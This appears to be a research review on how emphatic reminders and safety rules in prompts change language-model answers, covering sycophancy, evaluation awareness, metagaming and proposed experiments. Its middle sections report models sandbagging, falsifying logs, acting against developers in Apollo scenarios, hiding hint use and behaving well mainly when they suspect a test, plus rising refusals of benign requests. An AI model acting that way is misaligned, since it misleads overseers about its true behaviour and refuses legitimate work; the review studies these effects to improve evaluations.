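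The final answer usually reveals even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Keyword counts are too weak to support Young's interpretation of the gap as systematic suppression. Final answers normally omit much of the reasoning, and the word "professor" can appear in a trace without any acknowledgment that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

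Training can also increase a model's use of hints without making it more likely to acknowledge them. Young reports that Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints for reward, but that the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

### When following a hint is reasonable

A reminder can be evidence of an error if users tend to suspect sums that are wrong, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation. Responding to evidence isn't sycophantic, and Botas and colleagues give the example of a patient who changes their mind after a doctor's diagnosis. Their study therefore excluded prompts that gave the model new evidence.

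*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving towards a user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. On this view, an assistant may reasonably become somewhat less confident after a reminder from an informed user, but it is at fault if it moves too far. The paper also cautions that efforts to reduce sycophancy should be judged by how much useful updating they preserve, and it describes separating sycophancy from useful updating as an unsolved problem.

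*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and that the user's claimed level of expertise changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. If the models were weighing such hints as evidence, they should have agreed with experts noticeably more often than with beginners.

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, found more mixed results with 14 models and about 42,000 factual questions. Claims of expertise again made almost no difference. But users who said they were unsure had the least influence, and an incorrect opinion attributed to an outside expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than almost any other wording. Both findings are consistent with models sensibly treating opinions as evidence. Accuracy fell most, by 29 points, with the wording "We think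 the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" The word "we" is no evidence that X is true, but the question literally asks what "we" think, so some models may have reported the opinion they had read.

*BASIL* (2025) gives a model the same prediction either as an unspecified person's opinion or as the user's own. If nothing indicates that the user is better informed, but the model shifts further towards the prediction when it is the user's, the extra shift is deference rather than a response to evidence.

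A more modest defence of the reminder is that it may prompt the assistant to check again, which is sensible even if the user knows nothing about the sum. Seo and colleagues tested something similar by adding "Do not let me down with a wrong answer" after a stated opinion. This is close to a redundant rule, since the model should already be trying to answer correctly. Accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between these prompts and ones that said the answer didn't necessarily have to be accurate. So on average, the demand for accuracy didn't make the models much more careful or deferential. But the study's questions required recalling facts, and checking again helps more with arithmetic. Every prompt also contained an opinion, which may have hidden a weaker effect.

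### Separating careful checking from a shift towards "no"

Seo and colleagues compared each answer with the one the model gave before it saw an opinion, so they could distinguish useful corrections from harmful changes. The same approach would work for the reminder. Researchers would first ask about a mixture of correct and incorrect sums without it, and then ask about the same sums with it:

| Sum and first verdict | If the reminder leads to better checking | If it moves the model towards "no" |
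|---|---|---|
| Correct sum, "yes" | Stays "yes" | Sometimes becomes "no" |
| Correct sum, "no" | Sometimes becomes "yes" | Stays "no" |
| Incorrect sum, "no" | Stays "no" | Stays "no" |
| Incorrect sum, "yes" | Sometimes becomes "no" | Sometimes becomes "no" |

As with reminders about safety, researchers can tell the two apart only in cases where the model should say "yes". Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers should also ask some questions twice without the reminder and subtract the changes that occur anyway.

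Adding a second reminder, "Remember, you must confirm every correct sum", would make the test stronger. It also tells the assistant to do what it would do anyway, but it suggests the opposite answer. If reminders only improve checking, both should reduce errors on correct and incorrect sums. If the model moves towards the answer the user seems to expect, the original reminder should make it reject more correct sums, and the new one should make it approve more incorrect sums.

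## Stressed safety rules as a sign that a scenario is a test

A model that receives a pointed reminder may suspect that someone is testing it. Apollo Research, which checks whether AI models secretly work against the people responsible for them, reported many such suspicions in *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Often) Knows When It's in Alignment Evaluations* (2025). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether the model states this or only represents it internally.

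In four of Apollo's five tests, the system prompt gave the model a goal, and its task involved searching through files. In those files, the model found a memo showing that the developers or users wanted something different, and it had an opportunity to act against them. In the default version, Apollo also stressed the goal by including the words "YOUR goal at all cost", a statement that nothing else mattered, and an instruction to repeat the goal at every step.

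In some of its reasoning traces, Claude Sonnet 3.7 treated the memo as a test of whether it would stick to the goal in its system prompt. Apollo found no trace in which the model identified the real purpose, which was to see whether it would take a particular subversive action. So a model can recognise a test and still misjudge which answer is expected. If it concludes that the test rewards sticking to the stressed goal, it could take the action that the test is meant to detect.

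The fifth test was about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. Apollo gave the model ten multiple-choice questions in a subject such as biology and let it discover that its developers hoped for a low score and would remove some of its knowledge if it scored high. In one version of this test, the model mentioned an evaluation of its behaviour in up to 33% of its reasoning traces. When it suspected an evaluation, it usually recognised that the test was checking whether it would report its abilities honestly.

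Apollo treats 33% as a lower bound, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Four models that didn't reason before answering, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning turned off, mentioned a test at most 1% of the time. They may not have suspected a test, or they may have had nowhere to write down their suspicion.

Apollo also ran the first four tests without the stressed wording. Comparing the two versions could help show whether emphasis makes a model more suspicious, but Apollo draws no conclusion on this. The stressed wording was about a goal, not a safety rule, and the model's suspicions were mainly about the memo.

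### Why a rule and a temptation look like a test

Suppose a system prompt includes "NEVER give out a customer's address", and the first message asks for a customer's address. This could happen in an ordinary shop's chat window, but it is also what a tester would write, because a tester learns little about whether a model follows a rule if the model has no reason to break it.

Bayes' theorem shows how much each part of the set-up contributes. The numbers are again invented. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is a test. Half of all tests contain a stressed safety rule, compared with a fifth of ordinary conversations. An easy chance to break the rule comes up in 90% of tests and 2% of ordinary conversations. If the two features occur independently, these are the probabilities that a conversation is a test:

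| What the model sees | Probability of a test |
|---|---|
| Neither feature considered | 1% |
| A stressed safety rule | 2.5% |
| An easy chance to break it | 31% |
| Both | 53% |

A stressed rule is weak evidence of a test by itself, because ordinary developers stress rules too. It is stronger evidence when the scenario also includes a temptation to break the rule, since such temptations are much rarer outside tests.

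The rule also suggests which answer the tester would count as correct. In the 17 × 6 example, guessing the expected answer could turn a correct "yes" into a wrong "no". But in a safety test, the guess will often lead to good behaviour, because the tester usually wants the model to follow the rule. A model that refuses to give out the address may be following the instruction, protecting the customer or trying to pass the test, and a single refusal doesn't show which.

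### Features that make models suspicious

Researchers have asked models to guess why someone wrote a prompt and collected the models' reasons for suspecting a test. These include moral dilemmas, attempts to probe security limits, highly structured tasks, and artificial or conflicting constraints. The last group is closest to a stressed rule, but it concerns what a constraint requires rather than how forcefully the prompt states it.

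The measured rate of evaluation awareness also depends heavily on the method researchers use. Many models call most prompts tests when asked directly, even when the prompts come from real users, but their unprompted reasoning seldom mentions that a prompt might be a test.

Writing style alone can make a model suspect a test. For *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher and one in the style of an ordinary user. The researcher's version had longer sentences, technical terms and citations. Across several models and system prompts, it made models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to classify the conversation as an evaluation. Even when the system prompt described the conversation as real use, the models put the probability of an evaluation at 15% to 55%,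 though asking them directly may have raised these figures.

Baek and colleagues also compared versions of three models with and without reasoning, and the reasoning versions recognised tests more often, by 9.3 to 30.8 points. None of the paragraphs stressed a rule. But a long, precise safety rule with listed exceptions might lead a model to take the scenario for a test, even without capitals, because it sounds like a researcher wrote it.

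In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the same tasks in an exam-like version that resembled a marking scheme and a version closer to everyday use. The exam-like prompts lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, and made it less likely to give only the answer. Accuracy improved little or inconsistently. In programming tasks, the model more often put its code in the right format, but its corrections to the code were no better.

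The model may have given longer answers to the exam-like prompts because they asked it to show its work, while the everyday prompts asked for just the answer. This explanation doesn't require evaluation awareness.

In another of their comparisons, which is more relevant to stressed rules, praising caution made the model hedge more and give fewer confident wrong answers, with a modest gain in accuracy when it reasoned at length. Praising competence made answers shorter but riskier. Praise for caution implies a preferred kind of answer, much like a redundant instruction to be careful. The praise could also make the model more careful without making it suspect a test.

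### Announcing the test

The experiments with the clearest controls state openly that the model is in a test. In October 2026, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, published results for four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used 199 harmful requests and 200 benign ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Every prompt began by describing the model as a helpful assistant, and four of the five versions then added a note. The table shows how much each note changed the refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over all models and languages:

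| Added note | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| The service logs responses to improve quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| A safety team reviews responses for compliance with usage policies | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag labels the session as a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety evaluation that records unsafe responses as failures | +13.8 | +3.9 |

The explicit announcement increased refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language. In English, refusals rose by 10.6 points for harmful requests and 1.1 for benign ones. In the five Indian languages, they rose by 14.4 points for harmful requests and 4.5 for benign ones.

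The measure d′, used earlier for safety instructions, can show how much better the models became at telling harmful requests from benign ones. With the explicit note, average refusals rose from about 75.5% to 89.3% for harmful requests and from 6.0% to 9.9% for benign ones, which raises d′ from about 2.2 to 2.5. On the same scale, refusals of benign requests rose about half as much as refusals of harmful ones, so a good part of the change was a general increase in caution.

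This announcement also reveals the expected answer. If a prompt warns that unsafe responses count as failures, a model can infer that it should refuse without inferring anything about the tester. The subtler note about the safety team raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points more than the note about service quality, though neither mentions a test. Garg and colleagues attribute this difference to the suggestion of an evaluation. However, the safety-team note also reminds the model that usage policies exist, which makes it the closest of the four to a redundant safety rule. The words "safety" and "policies" alone could have made the models more cautious, as the salience account would predict.

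The models in this study didn't reason before answering, and newer reasoning models don't all respond in the same way. In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, a draft report from May, Jonnalagadda (2026) added a system-prompt note stating that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment (ordinary use after release). In a test with prompts about alignment, Qwen3-235B refused 5.4 points more often with the note, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6.7 points less often. Four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly changed.

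Jonnalagadda then tested each part of the note separately. No part had a statistically detectable effect on any model, although for Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 the three small estimates added up to roughly the effect of the whole note. This is weak evidence that no single part was responsible. If the parts contributed equally, each would have changed refusals by only about two points, which is less than the margin of error of nearly four points in the estimates for the whole note.

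The same report also compared refusals without any added note, using a collection of prompts that Apollo had published, each labelled as coming from a test or from ordinary use. The six models refused test prompts 7.5 to 13.0 points more often than ordinary ones, and the difference was statistically reliable for five of them. But the two groups of prompts differ in subject, format and how sensitive their content is, so the test prompts could have given the models more reason to refuse.

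These experiments show that several kinds of wording can make models suspicious or change how often they refuse. None of them compares a plain safety rule with a stressed one, so they don't show whether writing "NEVER" in capitals has either effect.

### Guessing what the test is for

A model that suspects a test may still have to decide what the tester is looking for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied how this decision relates to refusals. They chose 55 harmful requests because they often made Qwen3-32B suspect a test, and collected 500 of its responses to each. Another language model then classified the statements about the user's intentions in each reasoning trace.

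| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of abilities, such as following instructions | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety, such as whether the model will refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test with no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some requests may have been both more obviously harmful and more likely to suggest a safety test. To reduce this problem, Zhuang and Aranguri compared responses to the same request. On average, the model complied 57.3% of the time when it interpreted the request as a test of its abilities and 25.2% when it interpreted the request as a test of its safety.

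They also took traces that didn't mention a test and replaced one sentence with a statement about what the user was testing. Ten of the 11 statements changed compliance in the predicted direction. Compliance differed by 21.9 points between a statement about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The abstract and discussion both report that the model was more likely to comply when its trace described a test of its abilities, although one passage in the paper gives these changes the opposite sign.

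This is some of the best evidence that a guess about the questioner's purpose can affect a model's answer. But the researchers wrote the guess into the reasoning themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what would lead a model to make it. A stressed safety rule would presumably suggest a safety test, and so make the model more likely to refuse. Apollo's stressed goal could have the opposite effect by making the test seem to be about obedience.

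Calling a situation hypothetical and saying it is graded can also have opposite effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares 35 open models. Calling a harmful request hypothetical raised compliance by as much as 30 points in a few of them, while describing the situation as real or graded lowered it by 5 to 6 points. A hypothetical request may seem to have no consequences, while a grade implies a right answer. But since "real" and "graded" had similar effects, the models may have responded to how serious the situation seemed, without distinguishing a test from ordinary use.

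Baek and colleagues suggest that a model may misbehave in a test because it has picked up that misbehaviour is the answer AI safety researchers expect or would be interested in. They call this performative misalignment and regard it as a form of sycophancy. When they trained four models to be more sycophantic, all four became better at distinguishing researchers' writing from ordinary users', and the improvement was statistically significant in three.

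Better recognition doesn't show that the models were trying to please researchers. The sycophancy training increased misbehaviour by less than five points on the study's measures. Baek and colleagues take this as support for their view, because it shows that a model can become more aware of tests without becoming more misaligned in general. But it doesn't confirm the main prediction that a model will misbehave more when it thinks a researcher wants it to.

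### Evidence from inside the models

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They mainly use probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether the prompt is a test, from the activations. Steering changes the activations or the model's parameters to strengthen or weaken the model's representation of that property, which can show whether the representation affects what the model does.

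Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined both the activations and the responses of open models. In all six models that they probed, the activations at one or more layers distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations. At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to 1,000 test prompts showed no sign of evaluation awareness.

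The probe's score also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in most cases no better than for a random direction in the activations. But when the researchers steered four of the models towards the evaluation side, those models mentioned tests more, by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Heidari and colleagues examined one family of models at several stages of training. A model that had only learned to predict text could already distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations, and instruction tuning made the difference clearer. This suggests that models learn much of the distinction from ordinary text. But they may be learning something less specific than the term "evaluation awareness" implies. The conversations came from real users and the test prompts came from published benchmarks, so a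 probe could succeed by detecting differences in style or subject.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, controlled the prompts more tightly, using 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed mainly in whether the websites or organisations in them looked real or fictional. In three models, their probes distinguished passages of reasoning that mentioned a possible test from other passages with 92.7% to 95.4% accuracy. The probes used activations from those same passages, so they may have detected the topic of testing rather than a separate belief that the scenario was a test.

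Steering strongly affected the models' reasoning. On these requests, QwQ-32B showed evaluation awareness in 17.7% of its responses without steering, 57.9% when steered towards awareness and 0.8% when steered away from it. Steering affected behaviour much less consistently. For two of the three sets of requests, Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models carried them out. In the third, which involved using tools, steering towards awareness made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks in hypothetical settings. For tasks with realistic data, the effect depended on the model. Qwen3-32B, for example, carried out twice as many harmful tasks when steered away from awareness.

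So awareness of a test can make a model either more or less compliant. The effect may depend on how the model interprets the test's purpose, but models could also have learned different reactions to signs of a test without reasoning about that purpose.

A reasoning trace may not reveal which of these happened. Jonnalagadda found that the statement that this was an evaluation was enough on its own to make Qwen3-235B mention evaluations about 13 times as often, while Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned them more only when it received the full note. In an earlier part of the study, refusals rose by 21.7 points for Qwen3-235B and fell by 33.9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 even among prompts where the note hadn't changed whether the reasoning mentioned an evaluation. A monitor that only searched the traces for suspicions of a test would have missed these changes.

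### Metagaming

In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI describes a broader kind of reasoning, which it calls metagaming. A model metagames when it reasons about how someone might grade, reward or monitor it, and the scenario itself doesn't provide this information. Similarly, a tabletop player metagames by choosing a character's action using knowledge that only the player has. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use, and its guesses can be wrong.

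One of OpenAI's examples involves a rule against using code for intermediate calculations. The model's reasoning includes the point that code might make the answer more accurate, then the question of whether anyone would see it, and ends with a decision to follow the rule. The output complies fully, but the reason given is that someone may be watching, so the model might behave differently if its reasoning concluded that nobody was.

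Metagaming became more common while OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, before any safety training. The share of responses to alignment tests that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training didn't include alignment tasks. Metagaming also increased in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the rise.

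The researchers also varied the temptation in a sandbagging test, telling the model in both versions that it was in an evaluation. In the first version, a high score would prevent the model's release, which gave it a reason to do badly, while in the second, a low score would prevent release. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version. This is good evidence that a suspicious incentive matters more than the word "evaluation". It also agrees with the invented calculation above, in which the temptation contributed more than the rule.

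Later safety training had very different effects in different scenarios:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Values exceed a limit, and the model could falsify the log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| A high score on a test would have unwelcome consequences | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the first scenario, the model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI hasn't yet been able to tell which. The first scenario's prompt strongly stressed a goal and the second's didn't, but the scenarios differ in too many other ways to show what effect the emphasis had.

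Metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its programming assistant, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures count only metagaming that the models expressed in writing, and they come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable with each other or with the rates in tests.

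### What good behaviour in a test predicts

If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, its score in a test will depend on how often it thinks so. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, *g* its rate of good behaviour when it does, and *h* its rate when it doesn't. Its overall rate is then:

good behaviour = *p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it suspects a test (*g*) and 80% of the time when it doesn't (*h*). If it suspects a test in 90% of an evaluator's scenarios, it will behave well in about 97% of them. If it suspects one in only 5% of ordinary conversations, it will behave well in about 81% of those. The evaluator would expect about 3 failures per 100 ordinary conversations, but there would be about 19.

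A stressed safety rule could widen this gap by making the model suspect a test more often, which raises *p*, or by making the right answer more obvious once it does, which raises *g*. Neither would improve its behaviour in a conversation without the rule. Claude Opus 4.7, however, refused less often when Jonnalagadda announced an evaluation, so a test that it recognised might instead underestimate how often it refuses in ordinary use.

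The problem has already affected assessments of leading models. Baek and colleagues describe Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model almost never misbehaved but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the activations tied to this recognition, it misbehaved more. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

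A stressed rule can be appropriate in a test. Many commercial system prompts contain emphatic rules, and an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves in such a product should test it with the same prompt. The result may not apply to products without those rules. Evaluators can check by running the same scenario with a stressed rule, a plain rule and no rule. If the model behaves well only with the stressed rule, its good behaviour depends on that wording, either because it reveals the test or because it is a stronger instruction.

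## Telling inference about the speaker from simpler explanations

If the assistant rejects 17 × 6 = 102 after the reminder about mistakes, it may have inferred that the user suspects a mistake. But three simpler processes could produce the same wrong answer without the model considering why the user wrote the reminder. The reminder may be so salient that it weighs too heavily in the model's processing. The model may copy from the prompt, which would make the word "mistake" more likely in its reply. Or training may have given the model a habit of treating any emphasis as a command to follow strictly.

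### More attention to an instruction

Most current language models are transformers, whose attention weights add up to one, so a fixed instruction tends to get a smaller share as the conversation grows. To measure how this affects a prompt's influence, Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, placed the same text after two different prompts and compared the model's internal states. In small trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Repeating a rule late in a long conversation could therefore restore some of its influence just by bringing it closer to the reply.

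Xiang also increased the attention that models gave to an instruction without changing its wording. When the system prompt told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, the added attention raised the share of its long outputs that were entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. The prompt's writer gave no extra sign that French mattered, so more attention alone can make a model follow a rule more strictly. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) likewise report that models follow instructions better when their attention is steered towards the parts of a prompt that a user marks.

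As a side effect of the extra attention, the share of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs whose second half talked about the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. These figures overstate the problem, because Xiang forced the model to keep writing to a fixed length, and much of the talk was filler after the story had ended. When replies could end naturally in an eight-turn conversation, later turns mentioned the instruction no more than usual. But an assistant that gave the reminder too much weight might also keep bringing up mistakes, and a reader could easily think it had inferred that the user was suspicious.

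These experiments show that extra attention can have such effects, but not that capitals or repetition work this way. Dillitzer and colleagues found that capitals attract attention, but Xiang warns that attention weights are a misleading measure of a prompt's influence. Trained models give a lot of attention to the first token and to punctuation-like separators, which carry little information about the particular prompt. In any case, a model that infers the user's reasons also has to attend to the rule, so higher attention fits either explanation.

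### Copying words from the prompt

*Llama See, Llama Do* reports that putting a word in the prompt typically made it 10 to 100 times more likely to be the next word, even when the word was random, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. Most of these words had started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so they usually remained unlikely answers. Switching off a specific 3% to 10% of the models' attention heads largely removed the effect.

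Copying by itself doesn't favour a particular verdict on 17 × 6, because "There is a mistake" and "There is no mistake" both contain the word "mistake". Copying would be a better explanation if the reminder contained the answer, as in "say no if the sum is wrong".

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied copying in small agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. When a call fails, the agent's transcript normally keeps both the call and the error message. In six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this record raised the probability of repeating the failed call, among four possible calls, from 0.06 to 0.54. About 83% of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so most of it came from the call itself.

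Gumaan tested smaller changes to the transcript in two of the models. The table shows how much each one changed the log-probability of repeating the failed call, in nats. An increase of 0.71 nats roughly doubles a probability, and an increase of 0.07 raises it by about 7%. An asterisk marks an effect whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Change to the transcript | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Average |
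|---|---|---|---|
| The error message includes a second copy of the call | +1.31* | +0.10 | +0.71* |
| The system prompt says not to repeat a failed call | +0.16* | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| The same call fails twice | +3.06* | +3.61* | +3.33* |
| A bare note that an attempt failed replaces the call | −24.23* | −13.01* | −18.62* |

The second copy clearly increased repetition in the smaller model but had little effect in the larger one, a difference the average does not show. The instruction had no clear effect on average, though it slightly increased repetition in the smaller model.

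When Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 tasks by itself, the instruction reduced exact repeats from 31% to 24% of failed actions, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of tasks it completed rose from 42% to 58%, a statistically significant gain. Gumaan suggests that the instruction may have made the model more careful in general, which needn't involve a guess about the person who wrote the instruction.

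Copying was also weaker in the larger models of each family. We can't tell from Gumaan's tests at what size it would stop mattering, but it could be much weaker in the far larger models most people use. A model might also repeat a failed call word for word, but no one would expect it to answer a sum by repeating the reminder.

### A trained response to emphasis

If emphatic instructions in instruction-tuning data usually come with especially strict responses, a model could learn to respond strictly to emphasis wherever it appears. This would explain why some models overuse a tool when a prompt says they MUST use it.

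Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat capitals as a sign of importance even earlier, while learning to predict text. However, the text models in their study had all been trained further as assistants or reasoners, so the results can't show when the response to capitals developed.

There is better evidence that later training can change how strongly a model reacts to something in its prompt. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their fully trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and some prompts stated how common each kind of text was. The base models generally adjusted their answers less than this information justified, while most of the fully trained models adjusted them too much.

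Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's training data. This improved its judgements of newspaper and textbook material but reversed them for chat messages. Evidently, a fairly small set of examples can shift a model's answers in either direction, sometimes for the worse. Both results make it plausible that a model could learn to overreact to emphasis, though neither involves stressed rules.

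In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same base model, one on examples in which capitals marked the most important rules and the other on examples with capitals placed at random. If only the first reacted strongly to a capitalised reminder, training would clearly have taught it to do so. But it might have learned either to obey emphasis or to infer why people use it, so the researchers would still need to find out which.

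### Evidence from the model's internal states

If we ask the assistant why the user wrote the reminder, its answer may be incomplete. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found that a model's answers can leave out information its internal states contain. They studied spoken emphasis, meaning which words audiobook readers stressed. The task was to choose one of three levels of emphasis for each word in a written sentence.

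The table shows the results for Qwen3.8 27B. A probe of the model's internal states did better than the model's own answers.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, with no examples | 58.6% |
| Asking the model, with 500 examples | 62.0% |
| Giving each word its most common level | 62.0% |
| Probe on each word without its context | 62.9% |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 66.7% |

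The best prompt and the probe differ by less than five points, and this gap may come partly from how the models interpreted emphasis. Their answers seemed to give a plausible reading of the sentence, while the labels recorded how one person had actually read it. Still, an assistant's internal states could represent a suspected mistake even when its answer is that the user was "just being careful".

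The opposite problem is that a model can represent something without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that six models represented what the sender of a message wanted more reliably than they acted on it. When a sender wanted recognition, the default reply respected this only about 65% of the time and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. This failure occurred in three of the six models. Laubrock found a similar gap in several base models. Their internal states distinguished true from false negated statements almost perfectly, but their answers didn't use this information.

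Finding a representation of the user's suspicion in the assistant's internal states would therefore support the third step of the chain but not the fourth. To test whether the third step leads to the fourth, researchers would have to weaken that representation and check whether the reminder then had less effect on the verdict.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Researchers can also change the apparent reason for the reminder while keeping its wording the same. If the assistant's answer depends on why the user wrote the rule, the answer should change when the apparent reason does.

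The simplest change is to say where the reminder came from. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), which presents a probabilistic version of relevance theory, describes understanding as working out the intentions behind openly intentional acts. A line that an app adds to every message is not evidence of any intention about this sum, so its effect should be weaker if the assistant is inferring the user's reasons. If the effect comes from salience, copying or a trained habit, it should stay about the same, because the reminder itself hasn't changed.

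The user's knowledge should matter too. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) presents a model of human conversation in which how much people rely on what a partner says depends partly on what they think the partner knows. The assistant should therefore give more weight to a reminder from someone who has worked out the product than from someone who hasn't looked at it.

The direction of the rule is harder to test. The opposite reminder suggested earlier, "Remember, you must confirm every correct sum", contains the word "correct", which could favour "yes" through copying or salience alone. A better pair uses the same words in a different order: "Never call a wrong sum right" and "Never call a right sum wrong". Both are redundant, because the assistant already tries to avoid these errors. If their effects are opposite, the presence of the words can't explain them.

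Even then, the assistant might just be applying each rule more strictly. A model focused on never calling a wrong sum right will be less likely to say "right", whatever it infers about the user. So reversing the rule can exclude the simplest forms of copying and salience, but it can't exclude a trained habit without the other two tests.

| Comparison | If the assistant infers the user's reasons | If it doesn't |
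|---|---|---|
| "I typed the reminder just for this sum" or "My app adds the reminder to every message" | Less effect when the app adds it | Same effect |
| The user has worked out the product, or hasn't looked at it | More effect when the user has worked it out | Same effect |
| "Never call a wrong sum right" or "Never call a right sum wrong" | Opposite effects | Same effect if only the words matter, opposite effects if the assistant applies each rule more strictly |
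| The reminder, or a remark about a stamp with a printing mistake | Only the reminder has an effect | Copying gives both a similar effect |

Capitals don't provide as clean a test. When a user writes everything in capitals, a capitalised reminder doesn't signal a particular worry, so it should mean less to a listener who reasons about the writer. But the reminder also stands out less among other capitals, so the salience account predicts a weaker effect too.

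The explanations can also overlap. In relevance theory, information is more likely to influence a listener if it comes to mind easily, and also if the listener accepts it as true, so showing that salience matters doesn't rule out inference. If training has taught a model to discount reminders from an app but not from an informed user, that counts as inference here because the model's response depends on who wrote the rule and why.

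### An experiment with half the sums wrong

A full experiment needs harder sums than 17 × 6, because a model that already gets every answer right can't show any improvement. The researchers could use 500 products such as 347 × 86. Each would appear once with the right result, 29,842, and once with a wrong one, such as 29,742, giving 1,000 sums in total. Each question would start a new conversation, because a reminder repeated in every message would begin to look like boilerplate.

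The comparison prompts would include the question alone and the question with an unrelated sentence of the same length as the reminder. Comparing these two would measure the effect of adding any text. The statements about the user's knowledge would also appear without the reminder, because a user who says they have worked out the product may influence the verdict even then. The relevant result is therefore how much more the reminder changes the answer for an informed user than for an uninformed one.

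To measure copying, the researchers could use the definition in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026). For a word *w*, a question *q* and an added sentence *s*, it is the change in the word's log-probability:

copying = log P(*w* | *s*, *q*) − log P(*w* | *q*)

If the reminder and the remark about the stamp make the word "mistake" equally likely, but only the reminder changes the verdict, copying that word can't explain the change.

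The reminder should also come in several wordings, because an effect seen with only one could be due to a peculiarity of that sentence rather than to reminders in general. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much an assertive statement influenced models, and the average effect ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 percentage points across three types of prompt.

Half of the questions should ask "Is this sum right?" and half "Is this sum wrong?", because otherwise a model that tended to answer "no" to any question would seem to have inferred a mistake. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used such reversed questions to test 16 models. Four had appeared reluctant to approve an action mainly because they tended to answer "No", while the other twelve remained reluctant after the analysis allowed for that tendency.

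In their wider study, Dong and colleagues used a similar design to test 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They asked questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. The same knowledge was enough to answer both versions, but the correct answer depended on the room. They didn't test reminders, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the full set of comparisons described here.

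### Measuring readiness to report a mistake

Overall accuracy can't show how a reminder works. Dong and colleagues describe two models with almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely called the tool, even when it should have, and the other called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

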